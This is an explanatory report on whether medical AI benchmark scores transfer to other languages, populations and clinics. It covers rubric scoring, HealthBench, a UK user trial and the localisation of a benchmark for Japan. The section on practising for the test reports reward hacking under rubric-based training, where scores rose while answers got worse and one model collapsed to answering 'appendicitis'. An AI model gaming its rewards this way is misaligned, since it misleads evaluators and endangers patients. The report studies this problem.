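# Whether benchmark results for medical AI hold across populations, languages and care settings

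## Medical benchmarks and how models are trained towards them

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of health questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to show how well a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in text, "model" from here on) handles medical questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week already ask ChatGPT health questions.

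Suppose a ministry of health reads that a model has done very well on an English-language benchmark, and wants to use it in rural clinics. Nurses run these clinics, many patients speak a language with little written text, the pharmacy stocks few drugs, and the nearest hospital is half a day away. A care setting consists of its staff, equipment, available drugs, guidelines, connectivity and referral routes. The question of transfer is whether a result from one population, language or care setting holds in another. To answer it, the ministry needs to know what the score measures and what the developers did to raise it.

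### How a model learns to give medical answers

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text, adjusting its internal numbers step by step as it processes an enormous body of text. The model acquires medical knowledge at this stage from textbooks, journals and web pages. Most of this material is in high-resource languages, which have a lot of text available for training, rather than low-resource languages, which have little.

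Prediction alone makes a poor health adviser, since a likely continuation of a patient's question may be another question, or a popular myth. Alignment is the further training that makes a model behave as intended, here giving safe, accurate and suitable medical answers. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model practises reproducing good example answers. Much alignment work also uses preference data: people look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number, so that the preferred answers get the higher numbers. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, set out the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

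P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

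A preference label carries little information. It is the same whether a doctor preferred answer A because B missed a warning sign or because B rambled. This limitation has led to interest in rubrics. A rubric is a list of scoring rules for one question, and each rule, called a criterion, adds or subtracts points. Developers can use a rubric to grade a finished model or use the rubric score as the reward during training. In both cases, the grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

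### From exam questions to rubrics

Medical benchmarks used to be mostly exams. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the familiar ones: MedQA, with questions in the style of the US licensing exam; MedMCQA, with over 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams; and PubMedQA, with yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research. An exam question typically gives a vignette, a short written patient case, and answer options. This makes marking trivial, but the model never has to notice a missing fact and ask for it, or explain anything to a frightened parent.

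Strong models also score so high on tests of this kind that little room for improvement remains. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) re-ran eight shortlisted benchmarks with the same eight models and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models each scored at least 85 out of 100. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the clinical assistant DR. INFO, report that it scored 95.4% on US licensing questions and 0.68 out of 1 on the hardest part of HealthBench, the best-known rubric benchmark. The two scales are not comparable, and a vendor's figures for its own product deserve some caution, but only the HealthBench score leaves much room for improvement.

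### HealthBench and its scoring

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations. Each ends with a user's message, and the model under test writes the next reply. A language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, and filters then removed unrealistic ones. According to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. GPT-4.1 grades the replies against the rubrics.

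Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes:

- emergency referrals: sending urgent cases to care without sending everyone
- context-seeking: noticing that an important detail is missing, and asking
- global health: fitting advice to local resources, norms and diseases
- health data tasks: summarising notes, reading lab results, drafting documents
- expertise-tailored communication: writing differently for a layperson and a doctor
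- responding under uncertainty: hedging where the case or the evidence is unclear
- response depth: giving neither too little detail nor too much

Each criterion falls on one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Two subsets have their own scores. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations chosen for difficulty.

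A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score for one answer is

score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points available

In an invented example, a rubric grades answers to a mother who asks about her small child's diarrhoea. It gives +7 for telling her to seek care at once if the child becomes drowsy or cannot drink, +5 for explaining how to mix rehydration solution, and −6 for recommending an anti-diarrhoea drug that is unsafe at that age. An answer that gives the warning and recommends the drug, but doesn't explain rehydration, earns 7 − 6 = 1 of 12 possible points, or 0.08. Without the drug, it would have scored 7/12, or 0.58. An answer that only recommended the drug would score −6/12, or −0.5.

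Papers differ in how they treat negative scores such as that −0.5. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) describe the overall score as the mean over all conversations, with only this mean clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score before averaging, which hides how far the worst answers fall below zero. For two answers scoring 0.8 and −0.5, the first method gives an average of 0.15 and the second gives 0.40, so anyone comparing published scores should check which method was used.

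A rubric score is also not a percentage of correct answers. For their Chinese benchmark, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at top-tier hospitals to answer 285 cases, each with 30 criteria, and the answers met only 10.19 criteria on average. The low score presumably doesn't mean the physicians were incompetent, because they wrote what they thought each case needed, while the criteria covered everything that a full answer could contain.

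### What "60 countries" covers

The figure of 60 countries describes the physicians. An even spread would put four or five of them in each country, but the total does not show whether they were evenly spread. The figure is decent evidence that people with experience of many health systems contributed to the rubrics.

HealthBench is much weaker evidence about language. Zheng and colleagues describe it as English-authored and found no reported breakdown of its conversations by language. Hisada and colleagues work from an Italian conversation, so some are in other languages. OpenAI says the physicians in its network speak 49 languages, but a doctor who speaks Swahili may have graded only English conversations.

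*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) gives direct evidence that HealthBench can misjudge answers suited to a local care setting. It examined Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, and found that HealthBench sometimes gave low scores to answers that local clinicians would consider safe and usable, because the answers cited Indian laws or prices while the criteria assumed US legal protections and costs in dollars. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a critique by Kenyan authors, who object to the benchmark's neglect of tropical diseases, its Western clinical assumptions and its use of expert opinion in place of stronger evidence. They ran no evaluation, so it is unclear how much these flaws affect scores. *GAPS* (2025) adds that the rubrics have no formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence, which makes it hard to see why one criterion is worth more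 than another.

HealthBench has a global health theme, but few other benchmarks have anything like it. The InclusionMed Collaboration collected 388 medical benchmarks from May 2023 to September 2026. Of these, 88% included English, and 69% had a first-listed institution in the United States or China.

### When the benchmark becomes the target

Once a benchmark exists, developers train towards it, often without using any of its questions. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, that their feedback becomes rubrics, and that the company tracks its progress with HealthBench. Two projects from 2026 give enough detail to follow such a process from start to finish.

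In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tried a simple method. They randomly split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out ones, had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each training question with the rubric in view, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to imitate those answers. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the held-out questions fluctuated and showed no lasting gain. The improvement failed to transfer even within one benchmark, with no change of population or clinic.

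Lyu and colleagues' main method used rubrics as the reward. They took 7,034 medical questions from public collections of real chats, each with two answers, and three physicians marked the better answer. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to match the majority's choice, and physicians sent it back for correction until two of them accepted it. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, a judge model scored them against the rubric, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average of the eight. The small model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. A larger model's score rose from 15.0% to 33.4% with the addition of 119 general principles distilled from the rubrics and 16,872 further questions.

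These gains are large, but they are not clearly gains in medicine. Training on machine-drafted rubrics, without physicians' corrections, already raised the small model's score to 21.2% on HealthBench Hard. The corrections mattered more on the full benchmark, where they raised the score from 46.9% to 51.0%. With the corrected rubrics, the same model's score rose from 13.2 to 55.3 on a general creative-writing test, but only from 39.2 to 46.1 on a medical reasoning test. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly improves helpfulness and safety, and improves problem-solving depth much less. Much of what the model learned seems to be how to write the complete, organised and properly hedged answers that rubrics reward. Patients may well benefit from such answers, but a ministry should not interpret the higher scores as a gain in medical knowledge.

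ProMedical addresses a different weakness, which is that points for good content can outweigh the penalty for unsafe advice. In the diarrhoea example, the answer lost six points for the unsafe drug but gained seven for the warning, so it still scored higher than an empty answer. Geng and colleagues argue that a model trained on such scores can learn to trade safety for usefulness. Their rubrics therefore score safety, proficiency and bonus qualities such as empathy separately. They rank answers by fewest safety violations, then break ties by proficiency and any remaining ties by bonus qualities. In the version that produces a single reward, one violation deducts more than the best possible answer can earn, so the answer in the diarrhoea example would drop from 0.58 to below −0.4.

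Geng and colleagues used a reward model built on these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and report gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance. They measured these gains on their own test, which they built with the same pipeline as the training data, though from separate questions and with physicians checking every label. The model also scored higher on HealthBench than versions trained with rival methods, which is better evidence because other people wrote HealthBench's rubrics.

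Both methods reward answers that fit the rubric writers' assumptions. If a criterion gives ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance, training makes the model more likely to give that advice everywhere, including in districts that have no ambulance.

### How high the scores are now

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly at first. OpenAI reports 32.0% for its model GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average and that models still handled emergencies and missing context poorly. By November 2026 HealthBench was no longer much use for telling models apart. The InclusionMed Collaboration left it out of its index because the eight models it tested, from frontier models (the most capable, usually reached over the internet) to much lighter ones, scored so close together.

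Hicks and colleagues published a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. It has 525 cases in which clinicians ask a model professional questions, and its scoring adjusts for length so that a model cannot gain points just by writing more. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, checked the benchmark's criteria against clinical guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. This partly answers the complaint about expert opinion, although a criterion can follow one country's guideline and contradict another's. OpenAI first opened its ChatGPT for Clinicians only to verified clinicians in the United States, with pilots abroad to follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

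The InclusionMed Collaboration published results for HealthBench Professional in November 2026, broken down by the kind of expertise a case calls for. Five of its ten highest-ranked models scored as follows, out of 100:

| Model | Medical understanding | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
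| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.5 | 57.5 | 36.4 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 61.4 |

Benchmark scores depend heavily on the scoring criteria. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) tested 31 models on 333 encounters with simulated patients. The best diagnostic accuracy was 90.7%, but when a pass also required every necessary question and clinical action, the highest pass rate was 29.4%.

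### Accuracy, safety behaviour and ranking

Whether a result transfers involves three questions, and the table shows why the ministry should keep them separate. Two of them concern medical accuracy, meaning whether the facts, diagnoses and treatments are right for the patients at hand, and safety behaviour, such as sending an emergency to hospital, admitting uncertainty or declining to give dangerous advice. Across the five models, scores for medical understanding vary by about four points, while scores for safety and ethics vary by more than forty. Given this difference within a single benchmark, evidence that accuracy holds in a new language or clinic does not show that safety behaviour does too.

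A ministry choosing between models also needs to know whether their ranking transfers. A ranking can hold even when scores fall. If two models score 70 and 60 in English but 45 and 40 in the local language, the first is still better, but perhaps neither is good enough for clinical use. Hisada and colleagues found a milder effect in Japan when they compared a machine translation of HealthBench cases with a localised version, rewritten to fit the Japanese health system. The order of 18 models stayed much the same, but 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria flipped.

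Rankings also change with the type of work, even when the language and country stay the same. In the InclusionMed results, GPT-6 Luna ranked 8th of 22 models on clinical reasoning but 20th on tasks the model has to carry out itself, such as placing orders in a patient's record. GLM-5.3 ranked 14th for healthcare professionals and 4th for administrators.

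## Listing what must hold for a benchmark result to apply elsewhere

The ministry's first task is to write down the claim it wants to rely on, and then everything that must be true for the benchmark score to support it. "The model is safe" is too vague to check. A more useful claim might be that nurses in its rural clinics, typing in the local language, can use this version of the model to decide whether a sick child needs a referral, and will make no more dangerous mistakes than they make now. Each part of that claim could be false even if the rest are true. The benchmark used English text and nobody acted on the model's answers, so the score supports the claim only if those differences matter little.

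### A trial in which the benchmark result did not hold

In one randomised trial, they mattered a great deal. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play patients in ten everyday scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as identifying the conditions correctly if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

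When given the full text of a scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and chose the right action about as often as the people using the models. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

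The 61-point drop measures how badly the models' solo performance predicted their performance with people. It doesn't show whether having a model helped, which requires a comparison with the control group. If the control group had managed only 20%, the drop would have been just as large, but the models would have been useful.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave a UK participant part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

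### Splitting the gap into assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, offer a way to organise such failures. They write the gap between use and benchmark as a sum:

R_D − R_B ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

R_B is the model's error rate on the benchmark, and R_D is its error rate in deployment (real use). Each Γ (gamma) is the rise in errors from dropping one assumption. If every assumption holds, every Γ is close to zero and the benchmark result transfers.

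Raman and colleagues distinguish two types of assumption by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern the conversations: who writes the questions, how complete they are, and whether there is one message or several. An evaluator can test these by checking whether prompts and replies follow the same distribution in the benchmark as in a sample of conversations from the clinic. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether a patient follows the advice, or whether a convenient measure tracks the one that matters. Testing these requires data beyond the conversations. In a study of Nigerian clinics, for example, health workers liked the notes they wrote with a model's help but became no better at choosing which patients to test.

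For the Bean trial, Raman and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

| What they measured | Accuracy | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to one doctor-written prompt | 95% | – |
| Model's answer to one patient-written prompt | 83% | 12 |
| Model's answers over several turns with a patient | 64% | 19 |
| Condition the participant finally named | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses, 31 points together, come from task assumptions, and the last 30 points come from outcome assumptions. If this is right, a more realistic benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap in advance.

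The loss attributed to each assumption depends on the order of the steps, because the assumptions interact. A patient's message may omit a key symptom, and a longer conversation can either recover it or add confusion. Suppose the evaluator had first spread the doctors' complete descriptions over several turns. The model would still have received every fact, so accuracy might have fallen only to 90%. Switching to patients' own words would then have lowered it to 64%. In this invented example, the conversation format accounts for 5 points of the loss and the patients' wording for 26, instead of 19 and 12, but the total is still 31. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the individual figures as a rough ranking of what to test first, and give most weight to an assumption that causes a large loss in several orderings.

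The 30-point figure is also uncertain because it is a remainder, so it includes anything the first two steps missed. It depends on the counting method too. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, which averages about 69% rather than 64%. Using 69%, the loss at the final step would be 35 points.

An outcome assumption can also fail without the patient being at fault. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants had to choose among them without medical training, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. A model that clearly identified the most likely condition might recover many of the lost points, but testing this would require data on people's decisions.

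Hager and colleagues reported in 2024 that models which did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records.

### Filling in a BenchmarkCard

Raman and colleagues propose a short form called a BenchmarkCard to make assumptions visible before deployment. The benchmark's designers fill in one side once, with plain facts about how they built and scored the test. Anyone considering a deployment fills in the other side for their own setting. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) had already used the name for a longer template that describes a benchmark. That template has useful fields for languages, known limitations and uses that would misrepresent the benchmark, but no column for a particular deployment.

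The card below compares an invented benchmark, roughly like HealthBench, with one of the ministry's clinics. The first six questions follow Raman and colleagues. These cover conversations and decisions but leave out much of what differs between health systems, so the last five questions are additions.

| Question | Type | Benchmark | Clinic | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | – | General health advice | Helping a nurse decide on treatment and referral | Partly |
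| Who created the examples? | Task | Doctors, with a language model's help | Busy nurses typing on a phone | No |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Usually | Often no test results or medical history | No |
| One turn or several? | Task | One graded reply | Several short messages | No |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | The nurse decides, then the family decides whether to travel | No |
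| What outcome counts? | Outcome | Rubric points | Correct treatment, timely referral, recovery | Unknown |
| Which language? | Task | English | Local language mixed with English | No |
| Which guidelines? | Task | Whatever the rubric writers followed | National treatment guidelines | Unknown |
| Which drugs are available? | Both | Any standard drug | A short list, with frequent shortages | No |
| Which model version? | Task | The version tested in March | Whatever the app currently runs | Unknown |
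| Which patients? | Both | Mostly adults | Many small children and pregnant women | No |

A column full of "No" means that the score is weak evidence of whether the model will succeed or fail in the clinic, and it shows the ministry what to check. Some answers are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. For example, an evaluator can see from a conversation whether the model recommended a drug the clinic lacks, but not whether the nurse found a substitute or sent the child home untreated. Raman and colleagues concede that task and outcome lie on a spectrum.

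The row for the model version deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Even one version can give different answers to the same question. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment where researchers entered identical cases into ChatGPT several times. In 42% of cases, GPT-5 gave the right advice on some attempts and the wrong advice on others. Newer versions got fewer cases wrong every time, but gave inconsistent advice on more of them. The ministry should therefore record the exact version and how many times the evaluators ran each question, as well as the average score.

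Once the card is complete, Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages. The ministry would collect real questions from nurses, measure how much performance drops under each task assumption, and try to repair the large drops. It would then rank the outcome assumptions by importance and look for existing evidence on them, running its own behavioural study or randomised trial where there is none. Sometimes it could instead change how the clinic works so that an assumption is closer to true. For example, if families often ignore referrals, a follow-up phone call might lead more of them to go to hospital.

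Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that a few samples from the deployment setting are enough to test task assumptions. That seems right for large, common failures, such as a model that misreads the local language half the time. Detecting rare, dangerous errors takes many more samples. If 50 conversations contain no dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

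It is also unclear how much the cards help. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten benchmark users, most of them doctoral students, and collected feedback from about 25 benchmark authors. Both groups gave opinions about clarity. The users mostly liked the template and asked for sample questions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their card.

### Practising for the test

One easily missed assumption is that a model's score does not depend on how much it trained on tasks in the benchmark's format. A model trained on more such tasks may score higher than another with equal medical knowledge. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model practice before the test.

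The method first trains the model repeatedly on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model generates many responses to each question, the most common answer is provisionally treated as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards responses that match it. The model receives no new medical facts beyond the one labelled example.

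On diagnostic cases from Hager and colleagues' benchmark, practice raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. The first figure is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the model was failing at the format as well as the medicine. MedGemma-3-4B, a model with medical training, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Because models gained different amounts, comparisons between them changed. The clearest evidence on rankings comes from mathematics, where practice raised the correlation between models' rankings on two tests from 0.58 to 0.91. It also removed most of the advantage that fine-tuned mathematics models had over their base models, although models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some of theirs.

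To check whether practising on the test questions amounts to cheating, Wang and Heckel trained on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But when they skipped the first stage on the clinical cases, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time, because its answers only had to match one another to earn the reward. Their clinical test also supplied all the information in one prompt, so it doesn't measure whether practice helps a model question a patient.

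A low score on a new local test may understate a model's knowledge, and a high score on a famous benchmark may partly reflect training on similar questions. Giving all candidate models the same training before the test allows a fairer comparison of their knowledge. But unless the ministry plans to train the model further, nurses will use it as it comes, so the more relevant score is the one without extra training, on questions written the way nurses write them.

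Training towards a rubric carries a greater risk, since the score can rise while the answers get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with medical rubrics as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Adding up points had rewarded the model for meeting many easy criteria instead of getting the main decision right. Giving credit only when a whole group of criteria was met raised the consensus score to 36.8, still well below that of the untrained model.

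A language model graded the answers in that experiment, so the exact figures are open to doubt. But Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal with different judges. Even with a strong grader during training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Both experiments used fairly small models, and developers of larger ones may have better safeguards. Still, a ministry should ask whether a developer trained on the benchmark's type of rubric, and look for results on criteria the training did not use.

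### Could better benchmarks replace trials?

Some of the failures in the Bean trial look fixable with better tests. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models vague opening messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask first about facts that could change the urgency, this fell to 0 of 12. They found the problem and improved the models' behaviour without running a trial.

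The improvement was incomplete. The vomiting patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, but even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The test was small, with four cases and one run per model under each condition.

Simulated patients could make such tests much larger. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a simulator that varies patients' health literacy, so one patient might mention "the little white heart pill" while another names the drug. It also draws on evidence that real patients overstate or understate their symptoms. This is a clear improvement on tidy vignettes, but simulated patients who talk realistically may still not behave like real ones.

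Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with a language model playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult, and for naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated across scenarios. Exam scores were little better at predicting how people would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while people using it scored below 20%.

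Simulated patients resemble each other too closely. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models' answers to psychiatric questionnaires with those of real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. A system that interviews such patients rarely has to recognize that a symptom is absent. Basing each simulated patient on a real person's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. This improvement depends on data from real patients, ideally from the population that the system will serve.

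In their plain-language account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), Raman and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfect benchmark could not close the whole gap, because no benchmark can observe whether patients follow a model's advice. This is plainly true of conversation data, but it is less clear that every deployment needs its own trial. A simulator might eventually predict how people respond to advice, but somebody would first have to check it against real decisions. Once several trials have done so for similar users and tasks, a new clinic might reasonably rely on them. Raman and colleagues propose a shared database of trials for this purpose, similar to medicine's clinical trial registries. They also point out that medicine accepts surrogate outcomes, measures such as blood pressure that can stand in for a slower or costlier result once researchers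 have validated them.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how a model is used. A model that drafts a routine letter for a nurse to check probably doesn't need a randomised trial, but the case for one is much stronger if the model influences whether a child goes to hospital. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's authors, makes the comparison with new medicines in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026). *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which introduces a test of triage advice, warns that even a strong score on the test would not show that a model is ready for deployment.

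Better models might reduce the need for trials as well. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and The Decoder notes that it included no reasoning models and gave the models no task-specific instructions. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's authors replies that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Hua and colleagues' results from July 2026 support this, but only for the opening of a conversation. Neither source shows how large the full gap would be with today's best models, and it could well be smaller.

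A trial also needs its own card listing what must hold for its result to apply elsewhere. Bean and colleagues tested English-speaking adults in the UK who were acting out an illness, had internet access and could in principle call an ambulance. Their 34% result gives the ministry good reason to distrust a 95% benchmark score, but it is no better than that score as a forecast for nurses in a rural clinic.

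## Adapting the scoring rules and choosing who applies them

Before the ministry tests a model in the local language, it has to decide what counts as a good answer. If the scoring rules still assume another country's health system, a low score could mean that the model gave bad advice or good advice the rule writers never considered.

In the diarrhoea example, a six-point penalty for recommending an anti-diarrhoea drug lowered the answer's score to 0.08. Suppose the ministry's paediatricians find that the penalty is based on a rule from another country. The rubric writers may have been thinking of a brand with an unsafe ingredient, while the product sold locally under the same name has a different ingredient that national guidelines allow at the child's age. Once the paediatricians remove the penalty, the same answer scores 7/12, or 0.58.

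Adding a local rule can pull the score down again. If national guidelines require nurses to give zinc with rehydration solution, and the local rubric awards four points for this, the answer, which doesn't mention zinc, earns 7 of 16 points, or 0.44. The ministry therefore can't compare scores on its own rubric with published scores on the original, so it has to run every candidate model itself.

### A translated benchmark in Japan

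Japan should be a fairly easy place for a benchmark result to transfer to. Japanese is a high-resource language, and the country's hospitals are about as well equipped as American ones. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, machine-translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 answer them. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, using the original English rubrics. It scored 0.446, compared with the 0.479 that OpenAI had reported for English. Scores fell on all five axes:

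| Axis | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 |
| Instruction following | 0.631 | 0.395 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 |

Hisada and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the grader applying the English criteria too literally. In one conversation, a user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and the model suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The answer failed a criterion that listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. This example only partly supports their explanation, because the grader also marked the answer down for not recommending extra protein to help the user feel full, which is unrelated to Japanese food.

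The overall drop of 0.033 could come from weaker answers in Japanese, from translation errors, from a grader comparing Japanese text with English rules, or from rules that don't suit Japan. The experiment can't separate these causes. The researchers graded each answer only once, and no physician checked the grades.

Some low scores reflect poor answers rather than unsuitable rules. LLM-jp-3.1, an open model built for Japanese, scored −0.062. When a user with sickle cell disease asked about painkillers, it named two but gave no doses and left out danger signs such as chest pain and fever, which would be a serious omission in any country.

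The researchers then asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the benchmark by how well it fits Japan. Gemini labelled 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the rubrics. It seems to have labelled each rubric as a whole, although Hisada and colleagues describe the 39.1% as a share of criteria. The rubric labels add up to exactly 5,000, one per conversation, while HealthBench has 48,562 criteria.

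This greatly affects how much work localisation would take. A rubric has about ten criteria on average. If 9% of criteria needed changes, and these were scattered at random, only 39% of rubrics would need no changes (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). The finding is therefore compatible with about nine in ten criteria needing no changes.

Some of Gemini's reasons also look doubtful. It rejected a criterion about short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid for psoriasis, because Japan allows the drug only on prescription, but so does the United States. The criterion may well be bad for other reasons.

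### How physicians localised the rubrics

A later project had physicians check every rule. For JHealthBench-L, published in November 2026, Hisada and colleagues took HealthBench conversations with patients and other laypeople and adapted them in four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese. The researchers kept this plain translation for comparison.
2. GPT-5.5, now with web search, proposed a local version of each criterion and cited Japanese sources such as medical societies and package inserts. It had to leave the points unchanged and could not add or delete criteria.
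3. A specialist read each case as a whole and, for every criterion, chose the translation, the proposal, a rewrite or deletion. The specialist could also change the points.
4. Two physicians who had not worked on the case reviewed each criterion without knowing where its wording came from, and graded one model answer against it. A group that included physicians settled any disagreements.

The result was 79 consultations with 1,022 criteria. The specialists accepted GPT-5.5's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. The researchers planned for about an hour of physicians' time per case and paid roughly 860,000 yen in total, an amount a ministry of health could probably afford.

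About a third of the final criteria contain changes specific to Japan, such as local drugs, guidelines or emergency numbers. This is a better estimate than Gemini's sorting gave, but it doesn't apply to HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers deliberately picked cases with differing needs for localisation.

GPT-5.5 was good at replacing names but much worse at identifying rules that no longer made sense. In a case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have left a rule that penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. The independent reviewers found five criteria that still relied on foreign assumptions. In all five, a Japanese term made the criterion look local, so a reviewer who only skimmed for foreign words would miss the problem. One criterion named a Japanese institution that doesn't provide the service in question.

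More than a third of the problems the physicians corrected during quality control came from HealthBench itself and had nothing to do with Japan, so a country that only translates the benchmark keeps them. One criterion deducted eight points for a first-aid instruction that was desirable. One rubric gave seven points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted ten for the same advice.

### Why rankings can hold while verdicts change

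Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the translated and the localised version. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau was 0.817, so of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 models, 139 kept the same order and 14 swapped. The average score rose by only 0.027. Judging by tau and the change in average score alone, localisation hardly seems worth the effort.

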